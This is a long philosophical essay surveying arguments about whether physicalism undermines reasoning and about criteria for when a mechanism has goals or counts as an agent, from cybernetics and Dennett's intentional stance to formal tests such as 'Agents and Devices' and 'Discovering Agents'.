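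Haldane recalled in 1940 that fifteen years earlier he had been a materialist in the laboratory but not outside it, partly because he couldn't see what guaranteed that thoughts that depended on chemistry were logical. Reading Engels and Lenin, and later developments in science, changed his mind, and in 1954 he explicitly withdrew the argument. Karl Popper, in *A Revised Form of J. B. S. Haldane's Refutation of Materialism*, agreed that the original version fails, because a computer obeys the laws of physics and can also work in accordance with the laws of logic. But he thought a better version was available. When a computer breaks down and produces an invalid conclusion, it has made a mistake by the standards of logic. Popper argued that materialists can't appeal to these standards, because the standards are abstract and materialists deny that anything abstract exists.

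A physicalist could reply that selection or learning gave certain mechanisms the function of drawing valid inferences, a function they can fail to perform. Popper objected that valid inferences are not always useful. For example, "1 = 1" can be validly inferred from an important theory, but it is a worthless conclusion. But selection could favour a general ability to reason even if some of the inferences it produces are useless. Popper's stronger point is that we can't say what this ability is without the notion of validity. If validity is abstract, like facts about numbers, this is a difficulty for the claim that everything is physical, but it doesn't show that the minds that reason are non-physical.

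Malcolm (1968), in *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, gave a version of the argument that is about action. He imagined a theory of the nervous system that could explain every human movement not produced by an outside force, without mentioning purposes. Suppose the wind blows a man's hat onto a roof and he climbs a ladder to get it. If the theory fully explains his movements, Malcolm argued, he would have climbed in the same way without intending to get his hat. The same would be true of everyone's movements, so intentions would never have any effect. Malcolm thought the idea of an intention without any tendency to affect behaviour made no sense, so he concluded that if the theory is true, nobody has intentions.

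But asserting something is an intentional act, so anyone who asserts that the theory is true provides a counterexample to it. Malcolm compared this with a man who says that he is unconscious. The man can't truly say this of himself, but someone else can say it of him. In contrast, nobody can consistently assert the theory or have rational grounds for asserting it. Malcolm thought that science might in principle confirm the theory, and he did not conclude that it is false. He thought this left human thought with a contradiction it might not be able to resolve.

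The weak point is the claim that the man would have climbed even without the intention. If intentions supervene on brain states, he could have lacked the intention only if his brain had been different, and then he would probably have stayed on the ground. Malcolm considered three ways of resisting his claim: identifying intentions with brain states, treating them as effects of brain states that cause nothing themselves, and defining them in terms of behaviour. He did not consider that intentions might supervene on brain states without being identical to them. In a postscript he admitted that he hadn't really proved that the same movements can't have both a complete physical explanation and a complete explanation in terms of purposes.

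Eliminative materialists accept that there are no intentions or beliefs, and expect neuroscience to replace these notions as chemists replaced phlogiston. In *Saving Belief* (1987), Lynne Rudder Baker argued that this amounts to "cognitive suicide", because someone without beliefs apparently can't assert, justify or even understand the claim that there are none. Paul Churchland, a leading eliminativist, had already answered this kind of argument with a parallel. Vitalists, who thought that living things need a vital spirit, could have objected that anyone who denies this must lack vital spirit and so be dead, in which case the denial is meaningless noise. The objection fails because it assumes the theory of life that is in dispute. Similarly, Baker's argument assumes that asserting something requires having beliefs.

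Churchland's parallel is a good answer to the charge of self-contradiction. But someone who gives up beliefs still has to explain how a brain can test a theory and judge it inadequate, just as biologists who gave up vital spirit still had to explain growth and reproduction. Taylor's argument relies only on the need for this explanation. Unlike Lewis and Malcolm, she does not claim that physical explanations exclude reasons.

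### A test for judging and experimenting

Taylor does not specify exactly what a physical system must do to count as one of her agents. The following test is a reconstruction from her argument, and neither she nor her critics propose it. A system judges and experiments if:

1. it holds claims that can prove wrong;
2. it picks interventions for what they would reveal;
3. it revises its claims in the light of the results.

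Suppose a device has to find out which of two switches, A and B, controls a lamp, and starts by treating the two as equally likely. Flipping both switches would give it no information, because the lamp will change whichever one controls it. If it flips A alone, the lamp changes only if A controls it, so the result provides one bit of information, which settles the question. The device satisfies the second condition if the difference between the predicted results causes it to flip A alone.

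A device that always flips A would do the same thing on this occasion. To tell the two apart, someone could first show each device which switch works. The device that flips switches to find something out should then leave them alone, unless it has another use for the light, while the other will still flip A.

The third condition separates Lewis's two explanations of the man's fear. If the man thinks the dog is dangerous because he has seen it muzzled, he should become less confident when he learns that its owner muzzles every dog, however gentle. If his fear comes from a childhood bite, it may persist through any number of friendly meetings. Both beliefs have physical causes, so the important difference is whether those causes make the belief sensitive to evidence.

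A camera fails the test. But a laboratory that includes cameras can pass it, even if no one person there both chooses the experiments and revises the theory. A thermostat may satisfy the first condition, if its reading can be wrong, and its reading does change with the temperature. But it doesn't switch on the heater to find out whether the heater works. Laboratory robots that choose their own experiments are better candidates.

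Many agents would also fail this test, because it picks out only those that could have experimental evidence for physics. A spider that walks across a floor may not be testing anything, and a woman who raises her arm for a taxi is usually not doing an experiment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even beings incapable of intentional action seem capable of genuine agency, so it would be a mistake to use the test to decide what is an agent in general.

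If a wholly physical system passes, physicalists can use it to answer Taylor's question about what a physical experimenter would be, and her argument no longer gives a reason to think that physicalism undermines itself. That would not prove physicalism, because a dualist can accept that some experimenters are physical and deny that all are. Passing also wouldn't show that the system is conscious. If phenomenal-intentionality theorists are right, a system without experience holds no claims of its own, so it fails the first condition however well it appears to experiment. Even if a system holds claims of its own, passing would leave open whether finding out was its own goal or its designer's.

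## Arguments on when a mechanism has a goal

A laboratory robot might choose experiments for what they would reveal and still serve only its designer's goal. To tell whether it has a goal of its own, we need to know what it takes for any mechanism to have a goal, and one influential answer came from weapons research.

### Purpose as the correction of errors

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. As Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, this work led to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), a short essay by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow that helped to found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. They called behaviour purposeful if someone can interpret it as directed towards a goal, meaning a final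 condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite correlation, in space or time, with something else.

They argued that not all machines are purposeful. A clock has a use, but its hands are not moving toward any final condition. A gun may hit a target because someone aims it well, but it can just as easily fire at random. Their example of a purposeful machine was a target-seeking torpedo. Such a torpedo might steer using two microphones that pick up the noise of a ship's propellers. If the noise is louder on the left, the rudder turns the torpedo left. As the torpedo turns toward the ship, the difference in loudness shrinks and the rudder straightens. If the ship changes course, the difference returns and the rudder turns again.

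This is negative feedback: the remaining error controls what the machine does next, in a way that reduces the error. Suppose that the torpedo corrects its heading once a second, and that k is the strength of the correction. Then

new error = (1 − k) × old error

If the torpedo starts 40° off and k is 0.5, the error falls to 20°, then 10°, then 5°. If k is 2.5, the torpedo swings to 60° off on the other side, then 90° off on the first side, and misses the ship. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed a similar problem in people with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control this kind of feedback. One strength of their account is that it explains how purposeful movements go wrong as well as how they succeed.

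The account also removes an old objection to explaining things by their purposes, which is that a purpose seems to be a cause that comes after its effect. The torpedo turns because of its present error, not because of a collision that hasn't happened yet.

The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected that the definitions in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* were too broad. That essay counts any change in an object relative to its surroundings as behaviour, so a motionless object is behaving if other things move around it. It also leaves "correlation" undefined, and in the ordinary sense two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation. A clockwork toy that runs across the floor until it hits a wall ends up in a definite relation to the wall, but hitting the wall was not its goal.

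Requiring feedback excludes the toy, because no signal from the wall steers it. But Rosenblueth and colleagues did not require feedback during the movement. They allowed that a machine someone had set to run into a lamp could be purposeful even if it could not detect light. Such a machine seems to differ from the toy only in what its user intended. The account is much more plausible if we limit it to machines that correct their course as they move.

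Taylor's other objection was that a system can seek something that doesn't exist. A man can search the fridge for milk when there is none, so he never reaches a final relation to the milk, and no signals from it guide him. A torpedo can likewise search an empty sea. We could say that it is seeking a ship because it would turn towards one if one were there, but it would also turn towards a decoy that made the same noise. This raises the question of whether its goal is a ship or anything that makes that noise. Teleosemanticists ask the same kind of question about frogs, which snap at pellets as well as flies. Thermostats are easier to explain because their goal is a temperature, not an object. A thermostat responds to the gap between its setting and its reading, so it can aim at a temperature that the room has never reached.

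In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied that Taylor seemed to object to nearly everything in the essay, and complained that he had not said what he thought purpose was. Taylor accepted this complaint but denied that it weakened his criticisms. He was right, since we can see that a definition fails without having a better one.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

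The 1943 definition depends on how someone "may" interpret a movement. Daniel Dennett made interpretation central. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) described three strategies, or stances, that a person could use to predict a chess computer's moves.

| Stance | What it uses | What it costs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | The machine's physical state and the laws of nature | More calculation than anyone could do | Never, in principle |
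| Design | The program, assuming that every part works | Following the program step by step | When a part breaks |
| Intentional | The machine's goals and information, assuming that it picks the best move | Working out what the best move is | When a part breaks or the program plays badly |

Suppose a chess player leaves her queen undefended. From the intentional stance, she can predict that the computer will take it, unless doing so would lead to a worse loss. She doesn't need to know anything about circuits or code. The prediction is risky because it depends on what information she thinks the computer has and on her own skill at chess. It may also fail to single out one move, but it is still useful because most positions allow many legal moves and only a few sensible ones. Dennett thought that the best programs were already too complex for their designers to predict by following the code.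 He wrote that a player could always refuse to take the intentional stance toward the computer and "accept its checkmates".

In 1971 Dennett said only that it can be useful to treat a computer as if it had beliefs and desires, and that the choice of stance was pragmatic. In *True Believers* (1981), he made the stronger claim that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts is a believer in the fullest sense, and that there is nothing more to being one.

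This seems to imply that everything has beliefs. Dennett gave the example of supposing that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. We would correctly predict that the lectern will stay put, but he argued that it does not qualify as a believer, because everyone already knew what it would do and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. The same reply applies to a rock said to "seek" the lowest point it can reach. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* points out that the physical stance is already enough to predict very accurately how a rock slides down a slope.

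A natural objection is that this makes having a goal a matter of convenience, since an engineer can predict a thermostat without mentioning goals. Robert Nozick developed the objection by imagining Martians so intelligent that they could predict people's behavior from physics alone. If goals exist only for those who need them to make predictions, people would have no goals from the Martians' point of view.

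Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something. They could predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers would move as he phoned in an order for 500 shares. But unless they saw him as placing an order, they would not see that countless other movements, by him or another broker, would have had the same effect on the market. Dennett concluded that people can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but that how well it works is an objective fact.

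### Patterns that are there whether or not anyone sees them

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, tried to say what this objective fact is. One of his examples is a picture made of ten rows of ninety dots, in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones to form vertical bars. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Describing the bars takes far fewer, even if some dots are the wrong colour and the message has to correct them. If each dot has a probability p of being wrong, the best code for the corrections needs on average about

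900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] bits

Dennett says a pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone could come up with it. For example, we can describe a picture of bars made of 900 black or white dots by specifying the bars and then identifying the wrong dots. Identifying the wrong dots takes about 73 bits if 1% are wrong and about 730 if 25% are. If half are wrong, it takes 900 bits, as many as listing every dot, so the description is no shorter than the full list.

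Daniel Dennett applied the intentional stance, which predicts a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, to a chess computer in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that follows a few simple rules. A configuration of about ten trillion cells could form a general-purpose computer running a chess program. Every cell is visible, so anyone who applied the rules could predict the whole grid perfectly. But someone who realised that the configuration was playing chess could often predict its next move by looking for a good one, instead of computing trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps.

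Jerry Fodor thought that such patterns would be real only if they matched structures in the brain, such as sentences in an inner language. Dennett disagreed, arguing that birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics although nothing in a bird states those principles, and that natural selection could likewise have produced brains that behave as if they followed rules of reasoning. He also argued that patterns described in terms of beliefs have effects. A sign that reads "Free Lunch" would attract a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and its meaning to passers-by predicts this much better than the colour of its lettering.

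By this criterion, a pattern can be real even if not everyone can see it, but it need not be a pattern of goals. A planet's orbit also allows a short description of where the planet has been, though the planet has no goals. To attribute a goal, we need a description in terms of goals to work better than descriptions without them. For the lectern, "it stays put" is shorter than any description that gives it opinions. For the chess computer, the main alternative is a description of its program, which is longer but predicts every move correctly as long as the parts work. Whether the shorter, less accurate description is better depends partly on how much errors matter and how important it is to save calculation.

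Dennett accepted that two descriptions in terms of beliefs and desires might be equally good. He imagined Brown and Jones, who each predict what a woman called Ella will do. They usually agree, and when they disagree, neither is right more often. On one occasion Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Jones can count this as one of the errors he expected, just as Brown did when he was wrong about her ordering steak. Dennett thought that no deeper fact need settle which of them has described her real beliefs. This is hard to accept about suicide but easier to accept about simple mechanisms, and mathematical versions of the intentional stance can be used to work out when different goals fit the same behaviour.

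### Behaviour from a table

Dennett claims that a mechanism needs nothing more than predictable behaviour to have a goal, but *Psychologism and Behaviorism* gives a well-known counterexample. In it, Block imagined programmers who list every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's remarks are all sensible, and store the list in a machine. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence. When the person answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and prints the fourth, and so on. Block thought that this machine had "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it would always reply sensibly.

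He argued that a robot could work in the same way. If its senses could distinguish only finitely many inputs in a given time, programmers could in principle list a sensible movement for every sequence of inputs. The robot would then raise its arm whenever a person who wanted a taxi would. We could predict its behaviour from the intentional stance as well as we predict people's, but nothing in the robot would weigh whether raising an arm was a good way to get a taxi.

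The obvious objection is that nobody could build such a machine. Block discussed an estimate on which there are about 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words, and an hour's conversation contains about a hundred sentences. That makes

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that if intelligence simply is a capacity for sensible behaviour, a merely possible machine that has the capacity without the intelligence is enough to refute the claim. It is a good reply to a definition. However, it leaves predictable behaviour as strong evidence. If a real system of ordinary size copes sensibly with situations that nobody foresaw, it cannot be looking up every response, so something inside it must be working them out.

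Some philosophers don't accept that the example shows the importance of inner processes. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour itself shows its lack of intelligence. For instance, the machine couldn't discuss events that happened after the programmers finished. Block's answer to this example was that an intelligent person who had spent twenty-five years on a desert island couldn't discuss recent events either.

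Block's explanation of what is wrong with the table machine also helps with the laboratory robot. If the table machine makes a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of it first. But Block held that if engineers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, the intelligence would be its own, just as children's intelligence is their own even if they owe much of it to their parents. The same seems true of goals. If the designers chose each of the robot's experiments in advance, its behaviour reflects only their goals. But the robot is pursuing a goal itself if it works out how to achieve an aim, even when the designers gave it that aim.

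John Searle would say that even this robot has no real goal. He distinguished real intentionality from the kind we merely ascribe to things, as when we say a lawn is thirsty. He argued that if behaving as if it had a goal were enough for a thing to have one, water running downhill would be trying to reach the bottom. The lectern reply works for water, but Dennett was more willing to ascribe goals to lightning. An electrician had told him that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but sometimes "gets tricked" into taking a worse one, and had used this idea to protect Dennett's water pump. Dennett admitted that some such cases were only metaphors, but thought it would be an endless task to separate the systems that really have beliefs from those we find it handy to treat as if they do.

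Daniel Dennett argued that the difference between a simple thermostat and a system that really has beliefs is one of degree. A simple thermostat has states that we might call beliefs about the temperature. But with other connections the same device could control the level of water in a tank or the speed of a train, so little about the device ties those states to temperature in particular. Suppose that engineers give it an eye that can detect shivering people, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy its own fuel. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs it could do without being reorganised, and makes it more reasonable to say that it has beliefs about a particular room and wants that room warm.

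Searle can object that a more complicated as-if goal is still only an as-if goal. But he ties real intentionality to the capacity for conscious thought, which puts an unconscious torpedo in the same class as a falling rock, even though only the torpedo changes course when its target does. It seems reasonable to say that the torpedo has a goal in this limited sense, and to leave open whether it wants anything in the way a person does.

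### Useful to whom?

If "agent" is a useful way of describing certain physical systems, someone has to find the description useful, and whoever does so is presumably an agent. The account then seems to explain agents in terms of agents. "Rock" is also a convenient way of grouping particles, and *The Odyssey* exists as a story only for those who can read it. We can explain that grouping and reading by what goes on in people's brains, but appealing to people to explain agents seems to assume the answer.

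Dennett's 1991 criterion offers one way to avoid the circularity, because a shorter description can exist even if nobody uses it. The length of a description depends on the language it is written in, but for any two general-purpose programming languages, the shortest descriptions of the same data differ in length by at most a fixed number of bits, however much data there is. That number is tiny compared with a full record of someone's movements over a lifetime. But a very short rule already describes a thermostat, so the choice of language might decide whether a description in terms of goals is shorter. The circularity therefore seems avoidable for people but may not be for the simplest mechanisms. Someone also has to choose what to record, and a record of the positions of all the electrons in a chess computer would not list its moves.

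Others have tried to define agents without mentioning observers. One sketch starts with a universe regular enough to allow short descriptions. It then picks out things that persist by using up energy, as stars do, and among these, things that also contain a small model of their surroundings and use energy to maintain both the model and themselves. This avoids circularity only if we can define a model without mentioning anyone who uses it, as teleosemanticists try to do. Another proposal counts something as an agent if it performs a task better than any simple mechanism could. On this view, Garry Kasparov qualifies because no short and fast program plays chess as well as he did in his prime. Today's chess programs beat any human player, so whether he still qualifies depends on how short and fast the program has to be. The proposal also leaves open who chooses the task.

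A more promising reply is that a system is driven by a goal if, in different circumstances, it would have changed its behaviour where necessary to reach the same result. If someone opens a window, the thermostat keeps the heater on for longer, whereas the rock just stops if a boulder blocks its path. A second test is whether the system has a part that we could alter to make it pursue a different goal in the same way. The thermostat has a dial, and an engineer could retune the torpedo to the sound of a different propeller, but the rock has no such part. Neither test refers to an observer's convenience. They improve on the 1943 account, because the clockwork toy fails them and a torpedo in an empty sea can pass. They would not exclude Block's robot, though, since its table covers changed circumstances too.

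Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of artificial agents, accepts part of the circle. She argues that before we can do physics, we need to know what a theory is and how to tell a true one from a false one. In her view, this requires an agent that has hypotheses and could follow different policies, which are rules for what to do given what one has observed so far. This viewpoint agent is basic in her theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism. But its hypotheses describe the universe from outside and need not include any agents in it. The agent works out its place in that universe from what it knows about its own program.

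All other agents are programs that the universe is running and that score highly on a measure called g. Roughly, g is high if a program pursues some goal much better than a randomly chosen policy would. Like rocks, these agents result from a more basic description. But in Kosoy's theory, which programs the universe is running depends on the viewpoint agent's beliefs, so the theory still relies on an agent to explain the others. She thinks different agents in the same universe would probably agree about which programs are running, which would make the answer objective in a sense.

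This resembles Jessica Taylor's proposal to start from the agent, and physicalists can again reply that what a hypothesis describes need not depend on whoever holds it. Kosoy's hypotheses can describe a universe without agents. An agent is basic from its own viewpoint, but from another agent's viewpoint it is a program that the universe runs. Each agent can therefore be explained physically, although an agent always has to give the explanation. If Kosoy is right that agents would agree about the programs, this is no more circular than brain science, where people use their brains to study brains.

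## Formal criteria for telling agents from other systems

A rough test for agency is whether a system adjusts to changes in its surroundings, as a thermostat does when someone opens a window and a rock does not. This test depends heavily on the judgement of whoever applies it, so researchers have tried to replace it with explicit criteria. Some concern how a system is organised, and others how it behaves or would behave in other circumstances.

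### Systems that keep themselves going

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, base their notion of minimal agency on three conditions:

1. The system marks itself off from its surroundings (individuality).
2. It is the source of its own activity (interactional asymmetry).
3. It regulates this activity by norms of its own, so that it can succeed or fail (normativity).

The first condition requires an agent to set its own boundary, because if an observer drew it, someone else would have to draw the observer's. A living cell meets this condition because its chemical reactions build a membrane that keeps the reactions together. More generally, Barandiaran and colleagues count a set of processes as an individual if each process depends on another in the set, helps to sustain another, and would stop without the others.

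The second condition is harder to state, because a system and its surroundings always affect each other. An agent need not supply most of the energy, since a gliding bird lets the wind carry it. Nor must it control every moment of what happens. For most of the way down, someone diving into the sea moves much like someone falling off a cliff, and the difference is in how the fall began. Suppose that S is the diver's state, E is the state of the surroundings, and p is a condition such as having solid ground underfoot. In simplified form,

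dS/dt = F(S, E; p)

dE/dt = G(S, E; p)

Δp = H(S)

The first two equations do not distinguish the diver from her surroundings. The third does, because the diver's own muscles change p before gravity pulls her down. If a gust of wind blew her off the edge, the surroundings would have changed p.

The third condition excludes the tremors of Parkinson's disease because they serve no norm, even though the patient's body produces them. Conversely, when a mother cat warms her kitten, the warmth serves the kitten's survival, but the mother regulates it.

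By these conditions a rock is not an agent, because it doesn't rebuild itself or maintain its boundary. A thermostat isn't one either, although it changes the conditions in a room, because people decide what counts as part of it and set its norm, the temperature on the dial. Keeping the room at 20 °C doesn't help the thermostat continue to exist. A bacterium meets all three conditions. It builds its own membrane and powers its own swimming, and the food it reaches keeps its reactions going.

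Barandiaran and colleagues take metabolism as their model but do not require it. They allow that patterns of brain activity or social habits could also sustain themselves in the right way, so a machine without metabolism could in principle be an agent.

In their full definition, the changes an agent makes contribute to maintaining it. Taken literally, this implies that a bacterium isn't acting when it swims towards a chemical that poisons it. But they also say agents can fail, so they probably mean that such changes usually help. It is less clear how the definition covers a woman who runs into a burning house to save a stranger. One could say she is maintaining a self-sustaining habit or social role, but then we need to know which habits and roles count.

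Barandiaran (2025) argues in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* that agents involve a specific form of causation in which norms take the place of laws. The molecules in a cell must still obey the laws of chemistry, but a physicalist can accept a weaker claim, that those laws set no standard of success or failure and the cell's organisation does.

### Comparing two explanations of behaviour

To apply these conditions, we need to know how a system works inside. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, propose a test that needs only its behaviour. They turn two of Dennett's stances, the physical and the intentional, into competing hypotheses. If the system is a device, a rule that links inputs to outputs describes it. If it is an agent, it has a goal and usually takes the best step towards it. An observer who starts with equal odds can then apply Bayes' rule:

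P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

Here A is the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is an agent, and D is the probability of that behaviour if the system is a device. To calculate A, the observer averages the behaviour's probability under each goal she considers, weighting each goal by how plausible it was before she observed the behaviour. She calculates D in the same way, using the rules a device might follow instead of goals.

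Suppose a small vehicle starts in the middle of a large grid with four targets, one in each direction. It takes ten steps, all to the left, and reaches a red target. The observer thinks that an agent would be equally likely to want any of the four targets and would take the best step 90% of the time. Then

A = 0.9¹⁰ / 4 ≈ 0.087

because the other three targets add almost nothing. She also gives the device "always move left" a weight of 0.02 among all the devices, and no other device that she considers predicts this path. "Always move left" predicts it perfectly, so D = 0.02. The probability that the vehicle is an agent is 0.087 / (0.087 + 0.02), or about 81%.

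She can now swap the red target with the one at the top of the grid and run the vehicle again. If it still goes left, no single goal explains both runs, and the vehicle is almost certainly a device. If it goes up, she can rule out "always move left". But "move towards red" fits both runs and could describe either a goal or a simple rule. Orseau and colleagues think thermostats are borderline for this reason. The rule "if the room is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room close to the set temperature".

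The verdict can also change even if the vehicle stays the same. Suppose that after the first run the observer thinks of more devices that would have gone left, such as "move left until something blocks the way", raising D from 0.02 to 0.12. The probability that the vehicle is an agent then falls to 42%. If instead she had considered forty targets, only one of which would have led the vehicle straight left, A would have been a tenth as large and the probability about 30%.

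Orseau and colleagues accept this and call their definition relative. They point out that the observer's initial weights matter less as she sees more behaviour. This is true if the hypotheses predict different behaviour, but she cannot distinguish a goal from a rule that always produces the same movements, however long she watches.

They also suggest a less arbitrary way to choose the weights: halve a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit needed to describe it. The strategy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, then looks like an agent because "it wants to win at Go" is a much shorter description than a list of the network's numerical settings. A falling stone looks like a device because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola.

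This proposal has a problem if a device can be any program. One program could take any goal and work out the best step towards it, so every agent would also be a device with a description only slightly longer. Orseau and colleagues consider penalising devices that take a long time to compute. But the agent hypothesis carries no such penalty for its calculations, so almost everything might then look like an agent, and they suggest an extra penalty on goals to compensate. This is a reasonable repair, but it makes the line between agents and devices depend partly on how the observer penalises computation.

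They tried the test on a triangle that they moved around a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which were the possible goals. Each possible device determined the triangle's next move from its previous move and what was in front of it. There are about 10¹⁴ deterministic rules of this kind. The odds below are calculated from the probabilities they report.

| Path | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
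|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | Agent | 700 trillion to 1 |
| 100 random steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The fourth result depends on letting agents change goals. If each agent must keep one goal throughout, the same path favours a device by about a trillion to one. The test also classified as a device a triangle that turned whenever it met a wall. Avoiding walls could be described as the triangle's goal, but that goal was not on the list.

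Block's imaginary robot looks up every movement in a table. The test would probably classify it as an agent, because the test depends only on behaviour and the table would take far longer to describe than the goals the robot's movements seem to serve.

### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two objections to this test. First, when a system makes a single choice between two options, its behaviour is already so easy to describe that mentioning a goal can't make the description shorter. Second, the test depends only on what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as if that had been its aim. The rock is not a decisive example, because "it stays where it is" is also a short description, but a more complicated accident could cause the test to wrongly identify an agent.

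"Discovering Agents" defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximise its profit is an agent under this definition, because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because if the pipe were wider, the rock would stay the same size and let water past.

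They illustrate the definition with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It heads left or right, but the floor is icy. It ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7

and if it heads left, its chance is 0.3. The best policy depends on both p and q:

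| p (ends up where it chose) | q (cheese on the right) | Chance if it heads right | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | Right |

An ordinary causal graph of one trial contains only

direction → position → cheese

Kenton and colleagues add a mechanism variable for each of these, which specifies how it depends on whatever comes before it. The mechanism for position is p, the mechanism for getting the cheese is q, and the mechanism for direction is the mouse's policy. Arrows can also run between mechanisms. An experimenter who doesn't know what the mouse wants could find these arrows in four steps:

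1. Change p and keep q fixed. The policy changes, so there is an arrow from p to the policy.
2. Change q and keep p fixed. The policy changes again, so there is an arrow from q to the policy.
3. Make the chance of getting cheese the same wherever the mouse ends up. It no longer responds to changes in p, so its position mattered only as a means to the cheese.
4. Restore the link between position and cheese, but make the mouse's position independent of the direction it chooses. It no longer responds to q either, so it had been responding because its choice made a difference.

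The experimenter can conclude that the mouse's direction is a decision and that getting the cheese is its goal. The same experiments on the rock would reveal no arrow from the width of the pipe to the rock's size. The experimenter should keep each change in place over many trials, until the mouse's behaviour settles, because the mouse has to be able to learn about the change.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds every decision and every goal, assuming among other things that agents always choose the best policy and that only the mechanisms of decisions respond in the way the procedure tests for. Because the proof assumes that nothing else responds like an agent, it can't show that whatever responds this way is an agent. The procedure also wrongly counts a person and a robot assistant as one agent if they share exactly the same goal.

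Under this definition, a thermostat isn't an agent on its own, because its policy stays the same when its actions have different effects. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. Opening a window changes what the thermostat does but not its policy. However, its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, a program that learns by trial and error usually stops adapting once training ends, so Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished program.

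They discuss design and training, but the reasoning could extend to evolution. If sugar became poisonous, a bacterium that couldn't learn would keep swimming towards it. Its descendants might evolve to avoid sugar, so the agent would be the bacterium together with its lineage. Barandiaran and colleagues, by contrast, count the single bacterium as an agent because it maintains itself. The two criteria seem to test for different things: whether events can benefit or harm a system, and how it came to suit its circumstances. The second is relevant to whose goal a laboratory robot is pursuing. If only its designers would respond to a change in what its actions achieve, this is a reason to attribute the goal to them.

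A more serious difficulty is deciding what counts as a change of policy. If a policy is a rule for what a system does given everything it has received so far, the mouse may follow one policy all its life, one that includes "head left after finding cheese on the left several times". Its policy changes only if we treat each trial as a new start. In a comment on the online summary of *Discovering Agents*, a reader objected that the line between mechanisms and other variables isn't clear, and that people can change their whole policy in response to a single event. The definition still separates the mouse from the rock, because the rock doesn't respond no matter how we divide up time. But whether a system counts as an agent can depend on the modeller's choice of variables.

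### Degrees of goal-directedness

The same reader thought that agency comes in degrees. The odds in the triangle experiments measure only the strength of the evidence that a triangle is an agent, not its degree of agency. The triangle that took a roundabout route to the blue balloon pursued its apparent goal less efficiently than the one that went straight to the magenta balloon, but its odds of being an agent were much higher.

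A measure of degree could instead ask how much knowing a system's goal helps to predict what it does. Suppose that the vehicle on the grid takes the best step with probability r, and otherwise picks one of the other three directions at random. Compared with guessing among four directions, knowing its goal then provides an average of

r log₂(4r) + (1 − r) log₂(4(1 − r)/3)

bits of information per step. This is 2 bits if the vehicle always takes the best step, about 1.4 if it does so 90% of the time and about 0.2 if it does so half the time. If it takes the best step a quarter of the time, as it would by moving at random, the measure is zero. We would need to move the targets between runs, since otherwise a device that always goes left would get full marks whenever its supposed target was on the left. If the target is equally often in each direction, that device takes the best step only a quarter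 of the time, so its score is zero.

This measure does not reflect how hard the goal is to achieve. Vanessa Kosoy's g partly accounts for difficulty by comparing a program with randomly chosen policies. A vehicle that picked each step at random would take two particular steps about once in 16 attempts, but ten particular steps only about once in a million, so reaching the more distant target is stronger evidence of skill.

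Neither measure reflects how many goals a system can pursue. A thermostat may control temperature, its only goal, more reliably than a person hails taxis, but the person can also decide to walk. Reporting reliability, difficulty and range of goals separately may be better than combining them into a single degree of agency.

### Agents that set their own goals

In *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (January 2026), Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi divide agency into four levels: pursuing a goal, switching between goals, generating goals, and "agent determinism", in which the agent itself determines what it does. They object that many researchers, including Kenton and colleagues, model agents only from outside. Such models may predict what a system does without identifying the mechanism that starts its actions, and whether the system counts as an agent may depend on which level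 the observer has in mind.

The first complaint is partly right. Kenton and colleagues change how a system's actions affect the world, as well as observing its behaviour. But their experiments show only that the system's policy responds to these changes, not how the system works out its response.

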